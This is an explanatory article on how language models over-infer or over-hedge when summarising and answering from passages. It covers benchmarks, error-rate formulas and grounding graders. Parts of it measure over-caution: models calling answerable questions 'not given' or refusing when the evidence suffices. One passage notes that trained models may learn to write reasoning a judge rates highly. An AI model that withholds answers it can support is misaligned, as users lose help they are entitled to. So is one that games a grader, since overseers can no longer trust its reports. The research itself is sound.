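One medical abstract reports that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The summary presents a past result as a present fact and, more seriously, an association as a cause. If a user asked whether healthier habits prevent diabetes in these women, an answer of "yes" would contain the same error.

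For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They looked for three changes: a finding about particular people became a claim about a whole group, the past tense became the present, or a finding became a recommendation. The first change, which resembles reading "some" as "all", was usually the most common in the older models, for which they give a breakdown.

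Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 80 stated their conclusions without any of these generalisations. When asked only for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B added one to its summaries of 71 of the 80, ChatGPT-4o to 48, DeepSeek to 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14. In a separate comparison using full articles, experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the originals. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

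Some of these changes are minor. A switch to the present tense counts even if the summary begins "The results suggest", though a stricter count would leave out cases where only the tense changed. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the original, not whether they were true, which is the right comparison for a test of over-inference.

The pattern had not faded by March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study. Most of these overgeneralised more than the older ones, although Claude models stayed close to the original texts throughout. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that training a model to trust scientific sources may also make it overrate scientific claims, which could help explain the pattern.

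### Possible interpretations held too firmly

In one test, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" Asked what the parent means, most people choose "Please lower the volume", but a model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music." The apology is possible, but the only evidence for it is the sheepish expression, which could just as well show embarrassment.

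The example comes from *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a benchmark in which the same question has different implied meanings in different situations. People scored about 89 per cent on 400 difficult items. Most of the 12 models scored near 60 per cent, and the highest score in the results table is 67 per cent, for OpenAI's o3. Models also tended to attribute bad intentions to speakers. When an older sibling offered to carry some of a younger one's shopping, a model interpreted the offer as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

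Arai and Ren's choice of items exaggerates the gap. They kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which guarantees high human agreement. They then selected the 400 partly because models tended to disagree with people on them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent. The models also had to choose one of five interpretations, so the test shows which one they preferred but not how confident they were in it. To measure that, a researcher would have to let them answer "probably" or rate their confidence.

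### Literal readings of indirect answers

If Barb tells Alan "I have to work" when he asks about the party, a model asked whether she is going might answer "She doesn't say." That is accurate about her words but too cautious, because her reply implies that she isn't going.

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether language models can interpret indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023) uses the same format. In one exchange, Esther asks Juan whether it bothers him that his wife goes away on long business trips, and he replies, "Absence makes the heart grow fonder." The model has to say whether he means yes or no. According to later studies, models did better after being trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

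Some models still had a large literal bias in 2025. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), Mistral-large scored 83.6 per cent when speakers stated their intentions directly and 55.6 per cent when they expressed them indirectly.

By 2026, the best models were closer to people at recognising implied meanings in short written exchanges. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for people. In transcripts of real telephone conversations, it recognised 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for people. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play golf near home.

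Part of that gap may come from asking people and models different questions. People rated on a seven-point scale how likely each interpretation was, while models had to call it true or false. Someone who thinks the speaker probably plays golf might still hesitate to call that true.

Prompts can also reduce literal readings. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a summary of Grice's theory, told them to reason accordingly, and tested them on 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests and similar language. The summary raised every model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. Just naming the theory gave many models a smaller improvement. But the questions all came from categories in which speakers mean something other than what they literally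 say, so a prompt that made models look for hidden meanings everywhere would also have done well.

Users seem to value answers that respond to what their prompts imply. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied prompts such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", which implies a request for help. People rated answers as more relevant and higher in quality when the model's instructions spelled out the implied intention. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a confident wrong guess about what users want might also satisfy some of them.

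### Why fixing one error can increase the other

A model's answer depends partly on how strong the evidence seems and partly on how much evidence it requires before making a claim. An instruction such as "Use only what the passage says" may raise this threshold without making the model better at judging the evidence. The model then makes fewer unsupported claims but also rejects more inferences that readers would accept. Encouraging it to infer what the passage implies has the opposite effect.

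When Basmov and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reason step by step in 2023, it accepted fewer claims after phrases such as "I hope", where it should have rejected them, but also fewer after phrases such as "She realized that", where it often should have accepted them. Two versions of GPT-4 differed in a similar way. The March version accepted 84 per cent of simple inferences that do follow and correctly judged 70 per cent of the sentences with "allegedly" and similar words. The June version accepted 100 per cent of the simple inferences but correctly judged only 38 per cent of the sentences with "allegedly" and similar words.

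The summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected show the same trade-off. They tried adding an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table counts how many of the 80 cautious abstracts each model made more general, and how many of the 20 general ones it made more cautious:

| Model | Made more general, plain request | Made more general, accuracy instruction | Made more cautious, plain request | Made more cautious, accuracy instruction |
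|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 | 3 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

In every model, one type of error increased as the other decreased, although the counts in the last two columns are too small to mean much on their own. The instruction also had the opposite of its intended effect in three of the four models, so asking models to be accurate does not reliably make them more cautious.

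The trade-off between the two errors isn't inevitable. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B more literal about "some", but also raised its accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. Kou and colleagues also found that when two small models answered after only 128 tokens of reasoning, they recovered the ordinary reading of "some" without becoming less accurate about its literal meaning. Such a fix improves the model's judgement instead of only changing how much evidence it requires, and researchers can recognise it only by measuring both errors.

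### A test with three versions of each passage

The two errors are easiest to tell apart when the question stays the same and the passage changes. For the question "Did Mara miss the ferry?", the three versions are:

| Version | Sentence added to the ferry passage | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Probably |
| Cancelling | "The ferry was late that evening, and a storm then kept it in port." | No |
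| Stating | "She had missed the ferry." | Yes |

The combination of answers helps to identify the problem:

| Base | Cancelling | Stating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | No | Yes | The model distinguishes all three |
| Yes | No | Yes | Over-inference, though the model notices the cancellation |
| Not given | No | Yes | Over-caution |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model assumes the usual story and ignores the added sentence |
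| Probably | Probably | Probably | The model hedges whatever the passage says |

The same design works for other patterns. These two sets also stop a model from succeeding by answering "no" whenever a sentence contradicts what it expected:

| Question | Base | Cancelling | Stating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were all the other travellers in the café? | "Some of the other travellers were still in the café." *Probably not* | Add "Indeed, all of them were." *Yes* | Add "The rest were on the quay." *No* |
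| Is Barb going to the party? | "I have to work." *Probably not* | Add "But I'm coming afterwards." *Yes* | Add "So I'm not coming." *No* |

The 271 items in ImplicatureX similarly come with follow-ups that cancel the implied meaning, strengthen it or are unrelated to it. On 76 per cent of the short written exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning both recognised the implied meaning and became less confident in it after the cancellation. People did so on 90 per cent. On the telephone conversations, the figures were 34 per cent for the model and 72 per cent for people.

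Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted any fall in a model's confidence in the implied meaning as recognising the cancellation. For a model with downloadable weights, a fall from 99 to 98 per cent would count, even though the model still accepts that meaning. They estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers, so if all ten had already rejected the implied meaning, its confidence could not fall. The three-version test avoids both problems by requiring the right answer to each version.

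For "no" to be the right answer, the cancelling sentence must make the implied claim false. Some of ImplicatureX's follow-ups take the form "I'm not saying that you could help", which cancels the implication but leaves open whether the claim is true. The right answer would then be "not given".

A few precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- Tell the model that "yes" and "no" mean the passage settles the question, and that "probably" means an ordinary reader would think the answer likely. In everyday speech, many people would simply say that Mara missed the ferry.
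- Add an irrelevant sentence to the base version so that all three are about the same length, and vary where the added sentences appear.
- Put each version in a new conversation, so that the model can't compare them.
- Have several readers confirm the right answer to every version.
- Give credit for a set only if all three answers are right. With five options ("yes", "probably", "probably not", "no" and "not given"), random guessing would achieve this once in 125 sets.

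### Calculating the two error rates

The base versions supply questions whose answers the passage suggests. To calculate both error rates, a researcher also needs questions whose answers the passage entails and questions it doesn't answer, such as how old Mara's sister is.

over-inference rate = answers given as fact when the passage only suggests or doesn't give them ÷ all questions whose answers are suggested or not given

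over-caution rate = "not given" replies to questions with implied answers ÷ all questions whose answers are entailed or suggested

Questions with suggested answers count towards both rates because a model can get them wrong in either direction. In this invented example, a model answers 150 questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to be careful:

| Right category | Questions | Ordinary: as fact | Ordinary: "probably" | Ordinary: "not given" | Careful: as fact | Careful: "probably" | Careful: "not given" |
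|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 40 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 31 | 2 | 7 |
| Suggested | 60 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 16 | 38 |
| Not given | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 49 |

With the ordinary prompt, the over-inference rate is (24 + 5) ÷ 110, or 26 per cent, and the over-caution rate is (4 + 12) ÷ 100, or 16 per cent. With the careful prompt, the over-inference rate falls to 6 ÷ 110, or 5 per cent, and the over-caution rate rises to (7 + 38) ÷ 100, or 45 per cent. Yet the model gives 96 fully correct answers with each prompt, so its total score is 64 per cent both times.

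The rates leave out two milder errors: answering "probably" when the passage settles the question, and doing so when it gives no clue. Researchers should report these separately. They should also report over-inference for each category, because the combined rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. With the ordinary prompt, the over-inference rate is 40 per cent when the passage suggests the answer and 10 per cent when the answer is not given.

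Subtracting one error from the other would be worse, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Peters and Chin-Yee report such a net figure, which was zero for Claude 2 on 200 abstracts, even though the model had made 10 cautious abstracts more general and 13 general ones more cautious.

A measure from signal detection theory, which Kou and colleagues also use, can show whether the careful prompt improved the model's judgement. Here it compares how often the model offers an answer, as fact or with "probably", when the passage suggests one and when it doesn't:

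d′ = z(share of suggested questions answered) − z(share of not-given questions answered)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of question better. With the ordinary prompt, the model answers 48 of the 60 suggested questions and 10 of the 50 not-given ones, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. With the careful prompt, it answers 22 of the suggested questions and 1 of the not-given ones, so d′ is −0.34 − (−2.05), or 1.71. The careful prompt makes the model answer less often but hardly improves its ability to tell suggested answers from missing ones.

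## Making answers show what was inferred

A developer can let a model answer as before but require it to show where each claim came from, instead of telling it to be careful. The answer then has to follow a format that a reader or a program can check.

### A format that separates quotation from inference

A workable format has three steps:

1. Copy the words from the passage that bear on the question.
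2. Write each claim as a full sentence and label it stated, inferred or not given.
3. Under each inferred claim, list the premises, including any that the passage doesn't supply.

Suppose a user asks whether Mara missed the last ferry and what her room cost. A complete answer would contain this information:

| Words from the passage | Claim | Label | Premises from outside the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
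| "She took a room at the inn" | Mara took a room at the inn. | Stated | None |
| "due to leave at 9 p.m."; "reached the quay at 9.10 p.m." | Mara reached the quay after the last ferry was due to leave. | Inferred | None |
| The words above, and "put dinner off until the next day" | Mara probably missed the ferry. | Inferred | The ferry had left by 9.10. |
| None | What the room cost | Not given | None |

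The last column makes a fourth label unnecessary. A valid inference that needs nothing from outside the passage is entailed. The claim that Mara missed the ferry is only as certain as the premise that the ferry had left, which isn't in the passage. Some outside premises are certain, such as that the dead don't vote, so a checker should consider whether the premise could be false before treating the conclusion as merely likely.

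Most users won't want a table. The same content fits in three sentences: "Mara probably missed the ferry. She reached the quay ten minutes after it was due to leave and took a room at the inn, though the passage doesn't confirm that the ferry had gone. The passage doesn't give the price of the room."

The quotations come first because a model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on the text before it. A quotation added after the answer can support it but cannot influence it. *SCOP* (2025), a set of comprehension tests for language models, uses this order in its prompts, which ask for the supporting sentences and then for an answer that combines them. This order doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the quotations, so researchers should still delete the quoted sentences and check whether the answer changes.

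A program can check whether the quotations are genuine. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system whose code keeps a quotation only if it appears unbroken in the cited passage and has at least two words and eight characters. A model must also name the kind of inference it makes, and the code accepts only direct and numerical inferences. For a numerical comparison, the model must list every input with its quoted value and period.

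These inference rules blocked between 6 and 15 per cent of proposed findings, most often because of the requirements about periods. Some of the blocked findings were presumably wrong, so correct findings made up only some of that 6 to 15 per cent. But strict rules can reject sound inferences. A similar rule about days might block even the comparison of times in the ferry story, because the passage mentions Friday only when Mara arrives.

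Checking the labels is harder. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about scientific papers, mark the regions of the page that support each answer, and label each region's contribution. *Quotation* covers direct reading and minor rewording, *compression* covers condensing what the paper makes explicit, and *inference* covers comparison, calculation and reasoning. The model scored 75.7 out of 100 for finding the right pages and 53.2 for the right sections, but only 5.5 on a measure that combines the exact region with its label.

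That last score is a poor measure of labelling alone, because drawing an accurate box around a sentence or part of a chart is also difficult. Labelling is also hard to test because about 77 per cent of the regions are quotations, so a model that always answered "quotation" would usually be right.

### What abstaining costs

The "not given" label is useful only if the model applies it to the right questions. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Evidence to Judgment* on 736 questions, each with a few retrieved documents. For 128 of them, the documents didn't contain enough evidence, so the model was supposed to refuse.

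They compared a 40-word prompt with one of 1,965 words. Both told the model to answer only from the evidence and to refuse if there wasn't enough, but the long one also gave detailed rules. They then trained the same models to write out their assessment of each document before answering. In the table, refusal F1 combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of the 128 questions that the model refused. "Correct" is the share of 487 answerable questions, each with a single right answer, that the model answered correctly.

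| Model | Refusal F1: short prompt | Refusal F1: long prompt | Refusal F1: trained, short prompt | Correct: short prompt | Correct: long prompt | Correct: trained, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 42.9 | 88.1 | 75.7% | 56.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 77.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 25.5 | 93.4 | 71.0% | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 83.9 | 70.0% | 56.3% | 62.7% |

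With the short prompt, the untrained models almost never refused. The long prompt made them refuse more often, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 4 to 20 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest drop, chose correctly between answering and refusing 70.7 per cent of the time, below the 82.6 per cent it would have scored by answering everything. Refusals may not explain the whole drop, because the long prompt also required a complicated output format.

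Training produced far better refusals with a smaller loss of correct answers. Three of the trained models lost between 3 and 7 points in correct answers compared with the untrained models on the short prompt, and Llama lost none. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may refuse more sensibly without special training.

The study also comes close to testing whether quoting before answering helps. Mishra and colleagues tried an existing method called Chain-of-Note, in which a model without extra training first writes notes on each document. The three models tested with it refused none of the 128 questions, and each gave 2 to 5 points fewer correct answers than with the short prompt. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning led models to refuse between 32 and 85 of the 128 questions. Mistral-7B had the best refusal score with this method but lost 17 points in correct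 answers.

Writing out the evidence seems to help more once a model has learned to do it. Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the final answers alone. With the short prompt, these versions did worse on every measure than the versions trained to write assessments. The full assessments include a verdict on each document and a judgement about how the documents conflict, so the benefit can't be attributed to quoting in particular. The assessments also made the outputs about ten times longer.

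During training, the model could judge a document as supporting an answer, partially supporting it or irrelevant to it. Mishra and colleagues defined partial support broadly to include hedged or incomplete evidence, because a model that could only choose between useful and useless refused to answer whenever no single document was decisive. In the ferry format, "probably" similarly lets a model answer when a single passage supports the answer but doesn't settle it.

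### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a simpler version of the format that points to the evidence without quoting it or labelling the inference. After training, the share of supported claims for which Mishra and colleagues' models cited at least one document rose by an average of 36 percentage points. But the share of cited documents that supported the claim hardly changed. With the short prompt, it was between 71 and 80 per cent for the trained models, so a reader who trusted every citation would be misled by at least one in five.

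A second model can check the evidence before anyone sees the answer. In *ODKE+*, Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Apple that extracts facts from Wikipedia for a database. One model extracts a fact, such as a person's date of birth, and another checks whether the page supports it. The paper reports that this check reduced hallucinated facts by 35 per cent. A later stage, which compares and ranks competing values, helped raise precision from 91 to 98.8 per cent.

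The paper doesn't report how many correct facts the check discarded. Such losses hardly matter in a database if the facts can be added later from a better source. But a user with one document and one question loses the answer when the checker deletes a correct inference, so the over-caution rate should include these deletions.

### One answer under four graders

A checker's rule determines whether it deletes "Mara missed the ferry". Developers often call the approved claims "grounded", but different checkers use different rules.

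*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker to build test conversations about reference documents. The checker is instructed to accept paraphrases, summaries and "reasonable inferences", but to reject "unsupported extrapolation". Mishra and colleagues' grader accepts a claim if a document "entails or implies" it. When in doubt, it leans towards accepting the claim if a reasonable reader would agree that the document supports the gist of it, but it rejects claims that need outside knowledge or several leaps of inference.

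Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, use a stricter rule that a text must contain a fact or explicitly entail it. They use this rule to check whether a model's conclusion covers the facts in an expert review, but one can also use it to compare an answer with a passage. Khorshidi and colleagues require explicit support.

Applied literally to the ferry passage, the four rules give these verdicts:

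| Grader | "Mara reached the quay after the ferry was due to leave" | "Mara missed the ferry" |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Accept | Probably accept, as a reasonable inference |
| Mishra and colleagues | Accept | Probably accept, as implied |
| Jung and colleagues | Accept | Reject, because the passage doesn't entail it |
| Khorshidi and colleagues | Reject, if "explicit" excludes comparing two times | Reject |

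The rule can be unclear even within one system. Khorshidi and colleagues say their check tests whether the context explicitly supports the fact, but their sample prompt requires only that the fact can be "found from or grounded in" the context. A model following that prompt might well accept both claims.

The choice of grading rule can change a score more than the choice of model. In the invented example from the previous section, a model with an ordinary prompt presented 61 answers as fact, of which the passage entailed 32, suggested 24 and didn't give 5. A grader that accepts suggested answers as well as entailed ones would call 92 per cent of them grounded. One that requires entailment would accept 52 per cent, and one that requires the passage's own wording would accept none. With the careful prompt, the first two figures rise to 100 and 84 per cent. The careful prompt improves the score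 by 8 points under the lenient rule and by about 31 under the entailment rule, though the same answers are graded under both.

Some graders accept or reject an inference based on the kind of step it requires. Under the labelling guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), an unstated answer can still count as supported, for instance if annotators can reach it by calculating a number or paraphrasing the source. The guidelines' example of an answer to reject is that the US water polo team made the most of its extra-player shots, scoring on three of five attempts. The source gives the final score and each side's total shots, but neither shows how many extra-player shots the team took or scored.

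A more serious problem with marking inferences is that a grader may not notice the marking. Tang and colleagues instruct their checker to ignore hedges and to skip most claims that something is absent from the source. It would give "Mara missed the ferry" and "Mara probably missed the ferry" the same verdict, and would give no verdict on "the passage doesn't give the price of the room". This suits their purpose of finding unsupported facts, and a separate check covers unnecessary refusals. But using the prompt to reward a model would not encourage it to write "probably".

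Before using a grader to measure marking, a researcher should try it on three answers to the same question:

- "Mara missed the ferry" claims too much.
- "Mara probably missed the ferry" is right.
- "The passage gives no clue whether Mara missed the ferry" claims too little.

A grader that can't tell these apart will miss over-inference, over-caution or both. The test also needs claims that the passage states and claims that it entails, because "probably" is too weak an answer for either.

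People also disagree when they apply such rules. Jung and colleagues had two doctors decide whether a published medical review supported, contradicted or did not support each of 129 claims. The doctors chose the same label 69 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.52, and took about six minutes per claim. The model GPT-5.4 mini agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but any single verdict is still quite uncertain.

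### Verification with natural language inference

An NLI model can act as the grader without a long prompt. Chen, Choi and Durrett developed this approach in their 2021 paper *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* Their system turns a question and its proposed answer into a statement, so that "Did Mara miss the ferry?" and "yes" become "Mara missed the ferry". It also rewrites the supporting sentence to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Mara". An NLI model then decides whether the sentence entails the statement. The method helped identify which of a question-answering system's answers were reliable, and it flagged some right answers whose supporting sentence didn't cover everything in the question.

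The verdict depends on which claims were labeled as entailed in the NLI model's training data. Models trained on older datasets are much stricter about implied claims than a model fine-tuned on INLI, and a developer could use this difference. If a strict model accepts a claim, the answer can present it as fact. If only a lenient model accepts it, the answer should include "probably", and if neither does, the answer should omit the claim. The developer would need to check this boundary between stated and implied claims against human labels, since an ordinary NLI model can also treat an accusation as a fact, as De Santis and colleagues found.

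Newer systems often split a long answer into short claims and check each with a language model. Splitting can remove the words that mark a claim as inferred, for instance by turning "Mara probably missed the ferry" into "Mara missed the ferry". Jung and colleagues prevent some of these losses with a step that restores missing conditions and comparisons. Doctors judged 96 per cent of 469 extracted claims faithful to the original sentence. Anyone measuring whether answers mark their inferences should check separately that words such as "may" and "probably" survive the split.

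Another approach, DualCSE from *One Sentence, Two Embeddings*, represents a sentence's explicit and implicit meanings with separate embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Training on INLI moves a passage's explicit embedding towards the claim it states and its implicit embedding towards the claim it implies, and pushes the two embeddings apart.

The system decides whether a passage entails a claim by comparing the claim's explicit embedding with both of the passage's embeddings and using the closer match. The better version of the system was right 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent for a single-embedding system trained on the same data. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91.4 per cent. The test merged explicit and implied claims into one "entailment" label, so it doesn't show whether the system can tell them apart.

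DualCSE also scores how implicit a sentence is:

implicitness = 1 − similarity between its explicit and implicit embeddings

DualCSE correctly identified the more implicit of two INLI texts, a passage and a claim about it, at least 99.97 per cent of the time. But choosing the longer text was right 99.9 per cent of the time, because INLI's passages are nearly always longer than its claims. On another dataset, DualCSE scored 77 to 79 per cent, a little above the 73 per cent for choosing the longer text, while ImpScore, a system built for this purpose, scored 95 per cent. DualCSE's two embeddings may be useful for searching by implied meaning, but these results don't justify using them to label answers.

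### Grading the whole answer

A grader has to combine its verdicts on individual claims into a score. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google researchers introduced in December 2024, gives models long documents and uses several language models as judges. The judges first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately address the user's request. A remaining response counts as accurate only if the document fully supports it, so one unsupported claim fails it.

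Disqualifying unhelpful responses matters because a model could otherwise avoid unsupported claims by writing almost nothing. But a pass-or-fail verdict can't show whether an unsupported claim was invented or was a sensible guess that needed a "probably".

FaithBench, which Forrest Bao and colleagues released in 2024, has categories between those extremes. People labelled content that the source didn't support in summaries by ten language models. Such content is *benign* if common sense or general knowledge supports it, so that a reader would accept it. It is *questionable* if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and *unwanted* if it is plainly an error. "Mara missed the ferry" would probably count as benign or questionable.

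The benchmark concentrates on summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time. The categories describe how acceptable a claim is but don't record whether the model marked it as an inference. A benign claim can still mislead a reader who takes it for a quotation, for example in a legal dispute over whether Mara was on the ferry.

### Checking each step of an inference

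A list of premises is useful only if the conclusion follows from them. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, built a test to check this one step at a time. They collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models on questions about passages, and people labelled 2,044 steps for faithfulness. A step is faithful if the passage directly supports it or if it follows logically from the passage. Pairs of annotators agreed well (kappa 0.82).

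Under this rule, "Mara arrived after the ferry was due to leave" is faithful, but "so she missed it" is not. Pham and colleagues classify this error as an *overreaching claim*, a category that includes "asserting certainty from possibility". Overreaching claims made up about a third of the errors on questions from logic exams. Another category, *evidence neglect*, includes the opposite error of calling information missing when the passage contains it.

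Checking the final answer would miss many of these faults. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still ended in the right answer. The share may differ in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose traces that automatic judges disagreed about.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at finding faulty steps, with an F1 score of 81.5, but scored 72.1 at naming the kind of error. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 at finding faulty steps and 58.4 at naming the error. Two checkers did worse at finding faulty steps when Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types from the prompt. Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7.

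They also used such checks to train models. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was rewarded only for right answers, its score on the logic questions rose from 50.7 to 53.5, but the share of faithful steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 per cent. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both, to 56.0 and 74.6. Two larger models also did better on both measures with the extra reward than without it.

The gain in faithfulness is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B helped label the data that trained the reward model and was also one of the two judges that measured the result. The trained models may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this judge rates highly, and only human labels on their new reasoning could rule this out.

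Pham and colleagues' definition of the reward also doesn't separately account for a step that a model presents as likely. A model trained on it might learn to leave out the conclusion that Mara missed the ferry instead of adding "probably". Training a model to mark inferences would need examples of all three answers, with the highest reward for the one whose confidence matches the support in the passage.
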